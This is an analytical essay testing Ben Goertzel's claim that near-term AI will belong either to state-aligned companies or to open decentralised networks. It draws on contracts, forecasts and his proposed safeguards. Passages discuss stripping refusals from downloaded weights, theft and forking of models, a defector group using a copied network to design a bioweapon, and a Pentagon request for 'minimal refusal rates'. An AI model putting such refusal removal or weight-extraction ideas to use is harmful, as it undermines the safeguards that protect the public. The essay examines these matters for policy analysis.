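# State-aligned technology companies or open, decentralised AI: the case that these are the two likely near-term futures

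## The two futures and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across nearly all mental work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Researchers disagree about when either will exist, and there is a separate dispute about who will control them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks that in the next few years control could realistically go only to a few national governments and the companies close to them, or to many independent groups.

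Goertzel put the claim most plainly in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate with Liron Shapira on Shapira's podcast Doom Debates. He expects human-level AI around 2029, give or take a few years, then a significantly superhuman system within six to twelve months and a vastly superhuman one a year or two later. He worries most about the period in between, because people will still be trying to use the machines for their own ends. He asked Shapira whether it would be worse for a mix of groups in every country to each do their own thing with human-level AI, or for Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin to each control one for geopolitical purposes. He said these "seem to be the options on hand", and he considered a rational, democratic world government that sets the pace for everyone to be pleasant science fiction.

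Goertzel is building one of the two options, which doesn't make his claim false but does give him a reason to leave out others. He leads SingularityNET, a project that since 2017 has been building a network on which AI can run across many people's machines with no central owner. The project pays outside developers from a reserve of its own crypto tokens. Those tokens have since merged with others into one called ASI, which had a market value of $541 million at the time of the debate. When Shapira asked whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research, Goertzel said yes, because he thinks his own team will get there first.

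Some people in the industry think the period he describes has already begun. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published by the AGI Society, which Goertzel also leads. Results can depend heavily on how a test is run. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. If Huang and Brockman are right, the two futures forecast for 2029 should already be visible.

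### What it means to have a model

A modern AI model is a network of simple units arranged in layers, each passing numbers on to the next. Engineers call the strength of each connection a weight. During training the network processes a huge number of examples, and whenever its output is wrong an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Further rounds of training then shape how the model behaves. The developer ends up with a file of billions of numbers, and anyone with that file and large enough computers can run the model without the developer's help. Assembling the data, staff and computing power (usually shortened to "compute") for a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison, so it matters a great deal who holds it.

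Most users never have a copy of the model. They rent access to it, sending their words to a company's computers and getting an answer back. A model that outsiders can reach only this way, through the developer's service or its partners, is a closed model. In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Tim Scott (2026) lists what this arrangement lets the operator do: watch how people use the model, restrict them, raise the price, or withdraw access.

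An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Whoever downloads them can run the model privately, retrain it for other purposes and remove its refusals, and the developer cannot see or undo any of this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can close an open one. So a government that wants to limit who holds a model has to act before its release. Even after releasing one model, a developer can still keep its next one closed.

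Open-weight is also a weaker condition than open source. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, as Scott explains, an open-source AI system must include the complete code for training and running it and detailed information about its training data. Most open-weight releases lack these, so a downloader can alter the model but not rebuild it. More than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) were open-weight in 2025, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*. This figure counts models regardless of how good they are.

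### Four questions inside "open and decentralised"

The phrase "open, decentralised AI" conflates who may download a model, who trains it, who owns the computers, and who decides what happens next. A model can be open for download without being open in any of the other ways.

Z.AI, the Chinese developer that wrote the risk framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, has trained and released open-weight models, which anyone may download. But Tse and colleagues note that serving or retraining the largest open models takes substantial compute and expertise. Much of that compute comes from very few suppliers. Scott names Nvidia for advanced chips and Amazon, Microsoft and Google for cloud computing. All four signed a July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights. The people who downloaded Z.AI's last model have no say in what it builds next or whether it publishes the result.

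Decentralised training means training one model on computers in many places, often with different owners, over ordinary internet connections. A model trained this way is not necessarily open, because the group that trained it could keep the weights to itself. A company can also publish a model that it trained in a single data centre.

Goertzel wants decentralisation in all four respects. His software framework, Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary search, and he intends it to run on ordinary, scattered machines under rules that the participants set. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he contrasts this network with two things he considers dangerous, an "opaque corporate fortress" and an "uncoordinated swarm of black-box open weights". He therefore describes three possibilities, whereas the debate had two, and the many groups he described to Shapira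 could equally be the network or the swarm. He also concedes that wealthy participants might take control of the network's governance and that he has no proven way to stop them.

"Decentralised" also has a looser meaning. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a scenario study from the European think tank CFG, calls AI development decentralised when several competing actors share it. By that definition, AI would be decentralised if Trump, Xi and Putin each had an AGI. Goertzel means something much stronger, which the labels should reflect. The open, distributed path is a future in which many independent groups build, hold and run strong AI, and no single owner can shut the others out. The state-aligned corporate path is a future in which a few large companies build the strongest AI while working closely with, or under the direction of, a national government and its military. The state-aligned path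 includes futures in which several such blocs compete.

### Four cells, two futures

Two of these distinctions are enough for an initial classification: whether the weights are open and whether the developer has close ties to a state.

| | Close ties to a state | No close ties to a state |
|---|---|---|
| Weights closed | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic's Claude (disputable) |
| Weights open | Z.AI's open-weight models | Goertzel's Hyperon and OmegaClaw |

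The top left and bottom right cells are Goertzel's two futures. All four cells have a present-day example, although some fit better than others.

OpenAI keeps Astra's weights private and sells to the US military. According to Goertzel's summary of its policy blueprint, the company wants American leadership and a stronger federal safety institution that can draw on classified intelligence, but would give the government's evaluators no power to block a release. OpenAI therefore has a close relationship with the government but is not under its command.

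Anthropic is the hardest to place. It too keeps its weights private and has done military business. But *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) recounts that the White House pushed back when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the leading laboratories to slow down. Whether the company belongs on the right of the table depends on what counts as a close tie. If one contract is enough, hardly any large AI company is independent, and the top right cell is empty by definition, which is weak support for the two-futures view. If a close tie means that the government can steer what the company builds or whom it serves, the cell may contain many companies, and defenders of the two-futures view have to show that it won't stay that way.

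Z.AI raises the same difficulty from the other side. By its own account, it grew out of technology transfer from Tsinghua University, a state institution, and aspires to domestically developed models. This is evidence of the company's origin, but not of who controls it now. But in an interview with John Koetsier, in *AGI*, Goertzel treated China's government and its major companies as a single contender, which Koetsier's summary describes as state-backed and tightly integrated. If that is right, Chinese companies that publish their weights belong in the bottom left cell, which the two-futures view leaves out.

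Systems in the bottom right cell exist, but their independence and funding are limited. OmegaClaw, an agent from Goertzel's team, has its code on GitHub, and anyone can run it. However, it relies on standard large language models for much of its ability, so it depends on systems in neighbouring cells. Turner (2026), in *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders*, reported that the Sentient Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to keep AGI out of the hands of a few corporations, announced a $42 million programme of grants and investments for open developers in June 2026. That is less than the cost of developing one leading system from scratch.

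To get from four cells to two, Goertzel needs to show two more things. The first is that governments will take control of any closed developer that reaches the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. He did not always assume this. In the Koetsier interview he counted four contenders and listed the US government and the big American technology companies separately. That list shrinks towards the one he gave Shapira only if those two merge. The second is that states will stop their companies from publishing the weights of strong models. States also have reasons to do the opposite, and the OECD connects the open-weight efforts of the United States, China and France with national strategies for technological sovereignty and global influence.

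Two more possibilities don't fit in the table. One is that the leading developers slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei's essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, but by Goertzel's account Beijing denounced it as a "Cold War playbook". In mid-September, several of the people who would have to slow down backed the idea, but neither of the governments best placed to enforce it did. The other possibility is that both futures happen at once. Scott expects two tiers, with downloadable models spread throughout the economy while a few corporations own the most powerful systems and the infrastructure. The definitions allow this, and a single company can profit from both tiers.

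### Forecast and preference

Goertzel was asking for a preference when he asked Shapira which option he feared more, but he was making a forecast when he said that these were the options on hand. The two are easy to confuse, because a listener who accepts that there are only two options and dreads one of them has more or less agreed to the other. But someone could consistently think the state-aligned path far more likely and the open path far better.

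Pairs of futures that look similar are often meant to answer different questions. In *Two AI futures to choose from*, Ramez Naam compares a "Singleton", one supremely powerful AI built by trustworthy people, with a "Plural" world in which almost everyone has access to strong models, and he recommends one of them. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, published two detailed scenarios that it calls plausible, which is a weaker claim than likely, and expressly declined to prescribe a single preferred outcome. The blog post *All Watched Over* (2026) hopes for one future but forecasts another. It looks back fondly on the hobbyists who brought computing out of the age of IBM mainframes, then observes that today's AI is again large, expensive and increasingly military, which is a bad sign for a decentralised future.

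Goertzel argues that if strong AI can run on scattered everyday hardware, no government can find and limit it by watching a few giant data centres, and decentralisation becomes "not a preference but a fact". This hardware condition is the first of seven on which he thinks the safety of either path depends. His argument works as a forecast only if the condition is met. If strong AI needs giant data centres, keeping it closed remains possible, and people's preferences still matter.

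We can use theory to work out what follows if such a bottleneck exists, but only engineering can show whether it does. Experiments in decentralised training are the most direct test, because they show how large a model people can train over ordinary connections and how much speed they lose. Measurements of open models show who makes them and how far they trail the frontier, but even if there were no gap, one rich company could still be doing all the training.

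Contract records show which companies sell to which militaries, and for how much. They are weak evidence that a government controls a company, because a ministry can buy software without directing the company that makes it. Government orders, and cases in which a government and a company wanted different things, are much better evidence, but they are few and each has its own peculiarities.

Safety studies, incident reports and data on market concentration mainly help readers judge which future is preferable. They could still affect the forecast in one way, because a bad enough accident with an open model might lead governments to restrict the next one. Scenario studies test whether a path is coherent. CFG's study has five core scenarios with two endings each, but the coherence of these ten paths doesn't show which is most likely. In surveys, experts can estimate likelihood directly, but they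 are judging something that has never happened before and have no track record of predicting it.

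## The reasoning: why only two paths are said to be open

Goertzel put the two-futures claim to Shapira in the middle of a conversation, without a step-by-step argument. The rest of the debate and his essays supply the missing steps, which come to four premises:

1. People will go on building more advanced AI.
2. No legitimate world authority will govern it in time.
3. States will draw in or take over the companies at the frontier, through money, security and law.
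4. Only open networks can stay out of the states' reach.

If all four claims are true, the strongest AI of the next few years will belong either to state-aligned companies or to an open network. Events can confirm or refute the claims that building will continue and that states will absorb companies. Goertzel mostly assumes, rather than argues, that there will be no world authority. The claim about open networks is partly true by definition, because he wouldn't call a network open if a state controlled it.

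### Whether anyone can stop or slow the work

Goertzel calls halting AI development "next to impossible by this point" in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his reply to a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superintelligence would kill everyone. He gives his reasons in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, a response to Anthropic's proposal to enable laboratories in several countries to pause together, each checking that the others had stopped. Goertzel argues that such checks are possible only if frontier AI comes from huge training runs on computers that inspectors can find. Anthropic itself compared the scheme to nuclear arms treaties and admitted that those took decades to build. Goertzel adds that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, brings large economic benefits, so a rich country asking poorer ones to pause would be asking them to give up growth as well as military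 power.

These are good reasons to doubt a permanent, worldwide stop. They are weaker against a temporary slowdown among the few leading developers, which would involve far fewer parties and might allow time for a better arrangement. Goertzel himself once rejected a similar forced choice. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) denied that the only alternatives were throttling AGI development and plunging recklessly into the unknown.

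Goertzel is almost certainly right that no democratic world government will exist by 2029. But two governments could limit AI without one, by agreeing on which models are too dangerous to release. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis from mid-2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane suggested a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that might include China, and a dialogue on frontier models was up for discussion at the presidential summit in Beijing that May. The analysis predicts major political obstacles. The conclusion that only two paths are open therefore requires a bolder prediction than the one Goertzel made to Shapira. It requires that governments reach no effective agreement of any size.

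### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

The best-known forecast that states will absorb the frontier companies comes from *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI's alignment team, predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily", Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the government's relationship with the companies might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not expect it to seize them outright.

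His main argument was that a private company probably can't protect its weights against the full force of Chinese espionage, and would need the vetting, monitoring and guarded facilities that only a government can provide. He also thought that officials would never leave a decisive weapon under a chief executive's command. He expected them to step in once they understood what superintelligence was, whichever party held office.

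The government has the legal means to do much of this. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a route through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government used those powers to monopolise the necessary chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, and the government would achieve most of the effects of nationalisation without owning any companies.

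Money is not an obvious barrier either. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a unified national project could carry out a training run of 3 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027 instead of the end of the decade. The project would take a smaller share of US economic output each year than NASA did during the Apollo programme. Pooling companies' existing compute would alone bring progress forward by about a year.

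In a personal blog post, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts against events up to May 2026. Most of the forecasts about computing and energy had come true or were on course, but the political ones had mostly failed so far. There had been no merger, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and Washington had loosened its controls on chip exports, which Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten. This verdict is provisional because the deadline is still a year or two away. It is also slightly harsh, because Dubach treats the growth of defence contracting as a different version of the prediction, although Aschenbrenner thought a relationship like Boeing's was the most likely outcome.

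The Cairo Review describes the position in mid-2026 as state access without formal state control. An executive order had created a voluntary process for companies to show the government their models before release, and had rejected compulsory licensing. The analysis expects any further control to come in stages. The government would first demand information, then a say over particular releases, and then classified development and priority access to hardware. Nationalisation would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. Possible triggers include a model with alarming abilities in hacking or biology, a training run that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on one company's system, and a Chinese breakthrough.

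Later events fit this picture, in which the companies are close to the government but not under its command. In June, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the government might take stakes in them. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) noted that the accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. A month later, nationalisation was still only a proposal. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argued for it on the grounds that oligarchs shouldn't hold a weapon of mass destruction. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and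 Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier) makes a similar demand, but only if the companies lose investors' support.

Calls for government control of AI are poor evidence that a takeover is coming. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes the idea, points out that every major technological revolution eventually produces demands for central control. Many of those revolutions ended with private companies still in charge.

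The Chinese Communist Party can compel companies to cooperate far more readily than Washington can, which might seem to make China the easier case for Goertzel's argument. The Cairo Review argues that this power makes the state less likely to seize AI companies, because Beijing can already steer them through procurement, data rules, model registration and the allocation of compute. A takeover could also drive away the engineers who make a laboratory valuable. State steering may be enough for the two-futures view to hold, regardless of who owns the companies.

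The evidence strongly supports the claim that states draw frontier companies closer, but it doesn't yet support the claim that states take them over, at least in the United States. Goertzel's argument depends on something close to a takeover, because a company that sells to the Pentagon but can refuse it is part of neither a state project nor an open network.

### Whether open networks really stand outside

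Goertzel's plans raise a problem for the last premise. He told Shapira that he is launching OpenBGI, an organisation with a for-profit and a nonprofit arm, because SingularityNET needs more compute and more people. OpenBGI would sell subscriptions, at perhaps $500 a month for professionals, and would presumably be the largest user of the decentralised network. He doesn't expect to raise as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic, and hopes to compete by attracting volunteer developers, as Linux did, and by using the processors in everyone's phones and laptops.

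But OpenBGI will have bank accounts, employees and server farms, all of which a government can act on. If money, security and law draw every other company that reaches the frontier into alignment with the state, they should draw in OpenBGI too. Goertzel could answer that the code and the network would survive without the company. That may be true, but the network would then have to stay at the frontier without its largest customer and main source of developers.

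State pressure might also push people towards open systems. The Cairo Review observes that each time Washington gains more influence over releases, models outside its control become more attractive, particularly Chinese ones. But customers who switched to Chinese models would be leaving one state's reach for models developed under another state's oversight, which is not what Goertzel means by standing outside.

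### Personal computers and encryption

Technology has moved beyond the control of large institutions before. In the 1960s, many on the political left saw mainframe computers as part of the military-industrial complex. In *All Watched Over*, however, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, recalls Californian hobbyists who believed that small, cheap machines could make computing a tool of liberation. Their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Computing spread because machines became cheap enough for people to own, not because a treaty or law forced the change.

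The comparison fails on size, which mattered most in that story. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the resources used to train a model and how well it performs. Barak takes these laws to mean that greater intelligence requires ever more compute, data and power, so leading AI systems are growing larger, whereas computers in the 1970s were shrinking. A home computer may eventually be able to run a model with a given level of ability, but by then data centres will be running more capable ones.

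A second difficulty is that the personal computer didn't settle who would control computing. Hundreds of millions of people owned computers and still came to depend on a few companies. Goertzel wanted AI to be decentralised from 1993 onwards because the internet was decentralised. In Digital Money Box's *‘In ‘93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized’*, he admits he did not foresee how Google, Facebook and Tencent would build what he calls "huge centralized mirrors of the internet" in their data centres.

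The failure of US controls on encryption is a better precedent for him. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence to send it abroad. American companies responded by selling foreigners versions with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a group of ordinary computers could try them all. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with far stronger encryption, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. His supporters also published PGP's source code as a printed book, which people in other countries could scan to rebuild the software. In 2000 the government gave up most of the controls.

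Published weights are like the encryption program PGP, since anyone can copy them and no government can recall them. But one programmer with a personal computer could write PGP, whereas training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips. A government that can't stop people from copying a model may therefore still be able to stop them from training one. Dubach makes a related point that nuclear control worked because a bomb requires uranium or plutonium, and states could guard both. Chips resemble uranium in this respect, so we can infer little from the encryption precedent about who will train the next model. Even the encryption controls of the 1990s had some effect, because most foreign customers used the weak versions for years.

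### Goertzel's seven conditions

Goertzel accepts that neither openness nor central control is safe in itself. He says safety depends on seven conditions, which he calls "hinges", and claims that his own system, Hyperon running on a blockchain called ASI:Chain, does well on each.

Most of Goertzel's case rests on the chokepoint condition, which is about whether AGI will need giant data centres. He bets that it won't, partly because of how his system would learn. Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, in which the computer measures the error at the output and passes corrections back through every layer in turn. Machines that share this work must exchange a lot of data quickly. His team is developing an alternative called predictive coding, in which each part of the network predicts its neighbours' signals and corrects itself from its own errors, so it depends less on fast connections.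 But the engineering is unproven. He told Shapira that academics have explored such alternatives for some time and nobody has scaled them up.

Observability means being able to tell what a system is doing, including whether it has rewritten its own code or someone has copied it. Hyperon stores knowledge in a searchable graph, and its logical component leaves readable chains of inference. This is an advantage over a standard language model, whose goals outsiders have to infer from its behaviour. The advantage shrinks whenever Hyperon passes part of a task to a language model, as his team's OmegaClaw agents do now.

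Takeoff is the speed at which AI improves itself. If it is gradual, whoever reaches human-level AI first gains profit and prestige, but if it is sudden, they might control everything afterwards. Goertzel says nobody knows which it will be. He argues that Hyperon would at least improve in small steps that people could follow, but he also forecasts a significantly superhuman system within a year of human-level AI, which would leave people little time to examine those steps.

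Two of the conditions concern breakaway copies. The first, forkability, is whether someone can take a copy of the AI and run it alone for their own ends. Ordinary open weights fail this test. Goertzel says the intelligence of his network would lie in its shared knowledge, its many cooperating agents and its records of who is trustworthy, none of which someone would get by copying the code. The second, lead-scaling, is whether the network's lead over a small splinter group grows as more people join. He expects it to, because each participant adds to what the others can use. The internet has produced increasing returns of this kind, but most of them went to the companies that ran the largest platforms.

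The offence-defence condition concerns whether an early advantage in AI is more useful for attack or for protection. This can vary by field, depending on how quickly the harm occurs and whether defenders can foresee or repair it. Goertzel compares a transparent network with thousands of independent observers to an immune system, and thinks it would respond faster than one company's testers. He doesn't claim the same for engineered diseases, because even the fastest response can't recall a released virus.

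Stewardship covers the motives and competence of whoever is in charge. He argues that a company ultimately serves its shareholders and a state pursues its own dominance, while a network's aims would be some blend of those of its participants. That blend could still leave out everyone who doesn't take part, including most people in the poor countries he worries about.

### One discovery, with and without a chokepoint

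The conditions interact. Suppose, for example, that a team discovers how to build an AI that can do AI research as well as a good human scientist and improve its own code.

In the first scenario, the system needs an enormous data centre both to train and to run, so a government can find the building and demand entry or take it over. Inspectors can see the electricity bill and the staff, but they may not understand what the AI is doing. A thief who copies the weights gains little without a similar data centre, and volunteers with laptops can't contribute enough computing power to matter. If takeoff is sudden, the operator gains a large lead over everyone else and alone decides whether the AI works first on weapons or on defences, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how well the operator manages the AI. Goertzel's network can't run the system at all, so it isn't a contender.

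Suppose the same AI runs on a few thousand ordinary computers, and the team publishes it. No agency can list every machine that might hold a copy, so no one can enforce a pause. People can inspect the public network but not a private copy on a rented server. If a private copy works well alone, safety depends on the most reckless owner. Safety depends mainly on the network's governance if copies lose most of their ability outside the network and the network stays more capable than the alternatives.

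A growing lead over a stolen copy of the network protects people only where defenders can use that lead to prevent or undo harm. In an invented example, the copy starts with 60% of the network's ability and improves by 2% a month, while the network improves by 10% a month. The network starts out less than twice as capable as the copy and is about four times as capable after a year, so it is winning easily by Goertzel's lead-scaling test. But if 70% of the network's original ability is enough to design a dangerous virus, the copy reaches that level in eight months.

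The example also exposes a tension in the claim that there are two options, because the two futures depend on opposite answers to one engineering question, whether frontier AI has a chokepoint. If it does, states can dominate frontier AI, but open networks probably can't reach it. If it doesn't, open networks become hard to suppress, but states and companies can build the same systems, so neither side dominates. Goertzel can reasonably say that both futures are possible while nobody knows the answer. But he can't argue that a pause is hopeless because there is no chokepoint, and also that states will absorb everyone at the frontier because there is one.

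### Three weaknesses that Goertzel concedes

Goertzel identifies three weak points in his own case. First, a defector might need an advantage in only one field. He imagines a group whose AI is a tenth as intelligent as the global network but good enough to design a bioweapon, and who wait underground while the weapon kills most of humanity. He argues that secrecy wouldn't reliably prevent this either, because of espionage and reverse engineering. Second, a determined adversary with large resources, such as a state, might rebuild enough of the network's advantages outside it. Third, the richest participants could take over the network's governance.

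Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, offers a technical answer to the defectors and the rebuilders. He wants to ensure that no attacker with a given budget and time can extract enough capability for a separate system to cause a catastrophe, even when the network as a whole is far above that level. The component to protect is the one that chooses the next reasoning step. He considers this the hardest part of logical AI and thinks it would improve as the network learned from many fields.

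His method starts with secret sharing, which splits information into pieces that are useless on their own. In a simple version, the secret is the number at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each participant gets one point on the line. Any two participants can reconstruct the line and read off the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible answer. The network would split the reasoning controller among its machines in a similar way. The machines would then use multiparty computation, which calculates a joint result without pooling the inputs, and would reveal only the next step. No computer would ever hold the whole controller, so there would be no complete file to steal.

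An attacker could still corrupt enough of the machines, or watch the outputs for a long time and train an imitation. Goertzel admits both, and adds that the protection would be incomplete early on, before the network had much experience. It also would not stop authorised participants from asking for something terrible. His bioweapon example raises a further problem, because if a tenth of the network's intelligence is enough for a catastrophe, every stolen piece must stay below that very low level.

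This solution also has a drawback that he doesn't dwell on. He praised Hyperon because people could read its reasoning, yet here he proposes that nobody should be able to read all of the component that directs it. He does include audits, records of who approved each step and human review for the most dangerous tasks. Inspectors would see what the controller decided, but they would find it harder to predict what it would do next.

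Cryptography can't prevent the capture of a decentralised network. In DefiLlama's *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, the planned safeguards include delays before changes take effect and delegated proof of stake. Under delegated proof of stake, token holders elect a blockchain's operators, usually with votes weighted by the tokens they commit. Goertzel, the CEO, wants to offset the influence of wealth with votes weighted by reputation and constitutional limits on majority power. Without these measures, a few rich holders, or a state that bought enough tokens, could control the network while following its rules.

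Each weakness could also turn the open path into a different future. If defectors succeeded, the result would be many hostile groups. If a state rebuilt the network, that would lead back to the state-aligned path. Capture would put a small group in control, even though the source code was public.

### Barak's objection: institutions can still choose

In his July 2026 essay, Barak starts from the opposite view of the hardware, expecting AI to keep growing in ever larger data centres. He worries that the few parties able to afford them could capture all the economic value. Governments and companies might also hand more and more control to AI for commercial or military advantage. He thinks concentration of power could be the "default path".

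But he denies that the size of the machines determines who benefits from them or governs them. In *All Watched Over* he argues that people, institutions and legislators can decide how to trade efficiency and safety against individual autonomy. He rejects the idea that only the government and a few laboratories should have advanced AI, and doubts that safety justifies it. He notes that there were Soviet spies in the McCarthy years and that the National Security Agency was dealing with terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there, but he thinks in hindsight that the loss of freedom wasn't worth it. He works on AI safety himself, and he advises measuring both the risks and the safeguards without demanding perfect protection.

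If he is right, the chokepoint matters less than Goertzel thinks. A society could have giant data centres and still use law and competition to spread the power that comes from them. It would have closed models and large companies but no single authority in charge, which is neither of the two futures Goertzel describes.

Aschenbrenner appeals to the same American tradition but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Situational Awareness, he argues that superintelligence should be under the government's chain of command because the country's courts, elections and constitution have lasted for centuries, while corporate governance "collapsed the first time" anyone tested it. Barak thinks checks and balances work only while no single entity has a monopoly on intelligence. They disagree about whether the other branches could still restrain a president who commanded superintelligence. History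 can't settle this, because no president has had a workforce that never refuses an order.

Barak gives reasons to think a choice exists, but he doesn't predict that people will make it or propose a particular law. A law requiring the owners of the largest systems to sell access to everyone on equal terms would suit his aims, and it would leave the data centres where they are.

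## Contract records: what militaries buy from AI companies

Goertzel expects states to draw in the frontier companies through money, security and law. Contracts are the best record of the money, and they also set out some of the obligations attached to it. A lawsuit has made an unusual number of American contracts public.

### The awards of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which an AI system carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question at a time. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the Pentagon didn't specify the missions, although it had previously talked about intelligence analysis,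 campaigning, logistics and data collection.

A ceiling is the most the government may pay. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's contract in June 2025, it committed just under $2 million at signing, about 1% of the ceiling. Later accounts of the four contracts also give ceilings rather than payments, so the often repeated total of $800 million is the most the companies could earn from these awards, and the real figure could be far lower.

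Military use of AI has grown. In May 2026, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), reported that more than 1.3 million personnel had used the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, in five months. But that total includes anyone who tried a chatbot once, and it doesn't measure cost.

### What the lawsuit brought out

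The fullest account of the contracts is The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The news site sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, covering the four awards and later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

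All four contracts provide for the Pentagon and the companies to exchange information. The companies could receive test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they would report on how well their models performed, predict where the technology was going and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Their engineers and policy experts would also join Pentagon tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an imagined crisis. Google was to brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI.

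AI companies help shape what the Pentagon thinks it needs. They also forecast the risks of their own future products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. She thinks such forecasts tend to dwell on speculative dangers that suit the companies. The Pentagon has a reason to ask the companies, since they know their own unreleased models best, but that also makes their answers harder to check.

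An amendment dated 27 February 2026 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in each region. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the companies were far more closely integrated with the Pentagon than people had understood. The placement of engineers supports this, because a company that only sold licences would not need staff at a command headquarters. Goodfriend also doubts the companies' promises about autonomous weapons, because they had signed contracts that mention "autonomous systems". That phrase is weak evidence by itself, since it could cover an unarmed supply drone.

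None of the terms that The Intercept describes lets the Pentagon steer what these companies build or whom else they serve, which is the important question for the two-futures claim. This is uncertain, however, because the government blacked out the descriptions of several items it later added to its order.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Developers train their models to decline some requests, such as help with making a weapon. In one of the released documents, an updated OpenAI contract labelled P00003, the Pentagon asks for a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes the dispute over whether OpenAI agreed to this request.

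OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the Pentagon had proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the executed contract doesn't include it. The Pentagon also called the document a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was labelled a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003 that day. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the executed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

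By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon made the request. It is unclear whether the company ever accepted it, and publishing the signed version would settle the matter. The Intercept isn't a neutral party, because it is suing OpenAI for using its articles to train ChatGPT, but it published the documents for others to read.

It is also unclear how much the clause would have changed. An ordinary chatbot might refuse to summarise a manual for an artillery shell, which would make it useless to an artillery officer. A military could reasonably want to remove such refusals. But the same wording could also cover refusals that protect civilians, and because the surrounding text is redacted, readers can't tell which the Pentagon meant.

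### Terms for classified use

The February amendment let the military use OpenAI's models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes some of the wording and lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract starts with a broad permission to use the models for "all lawful purposes".

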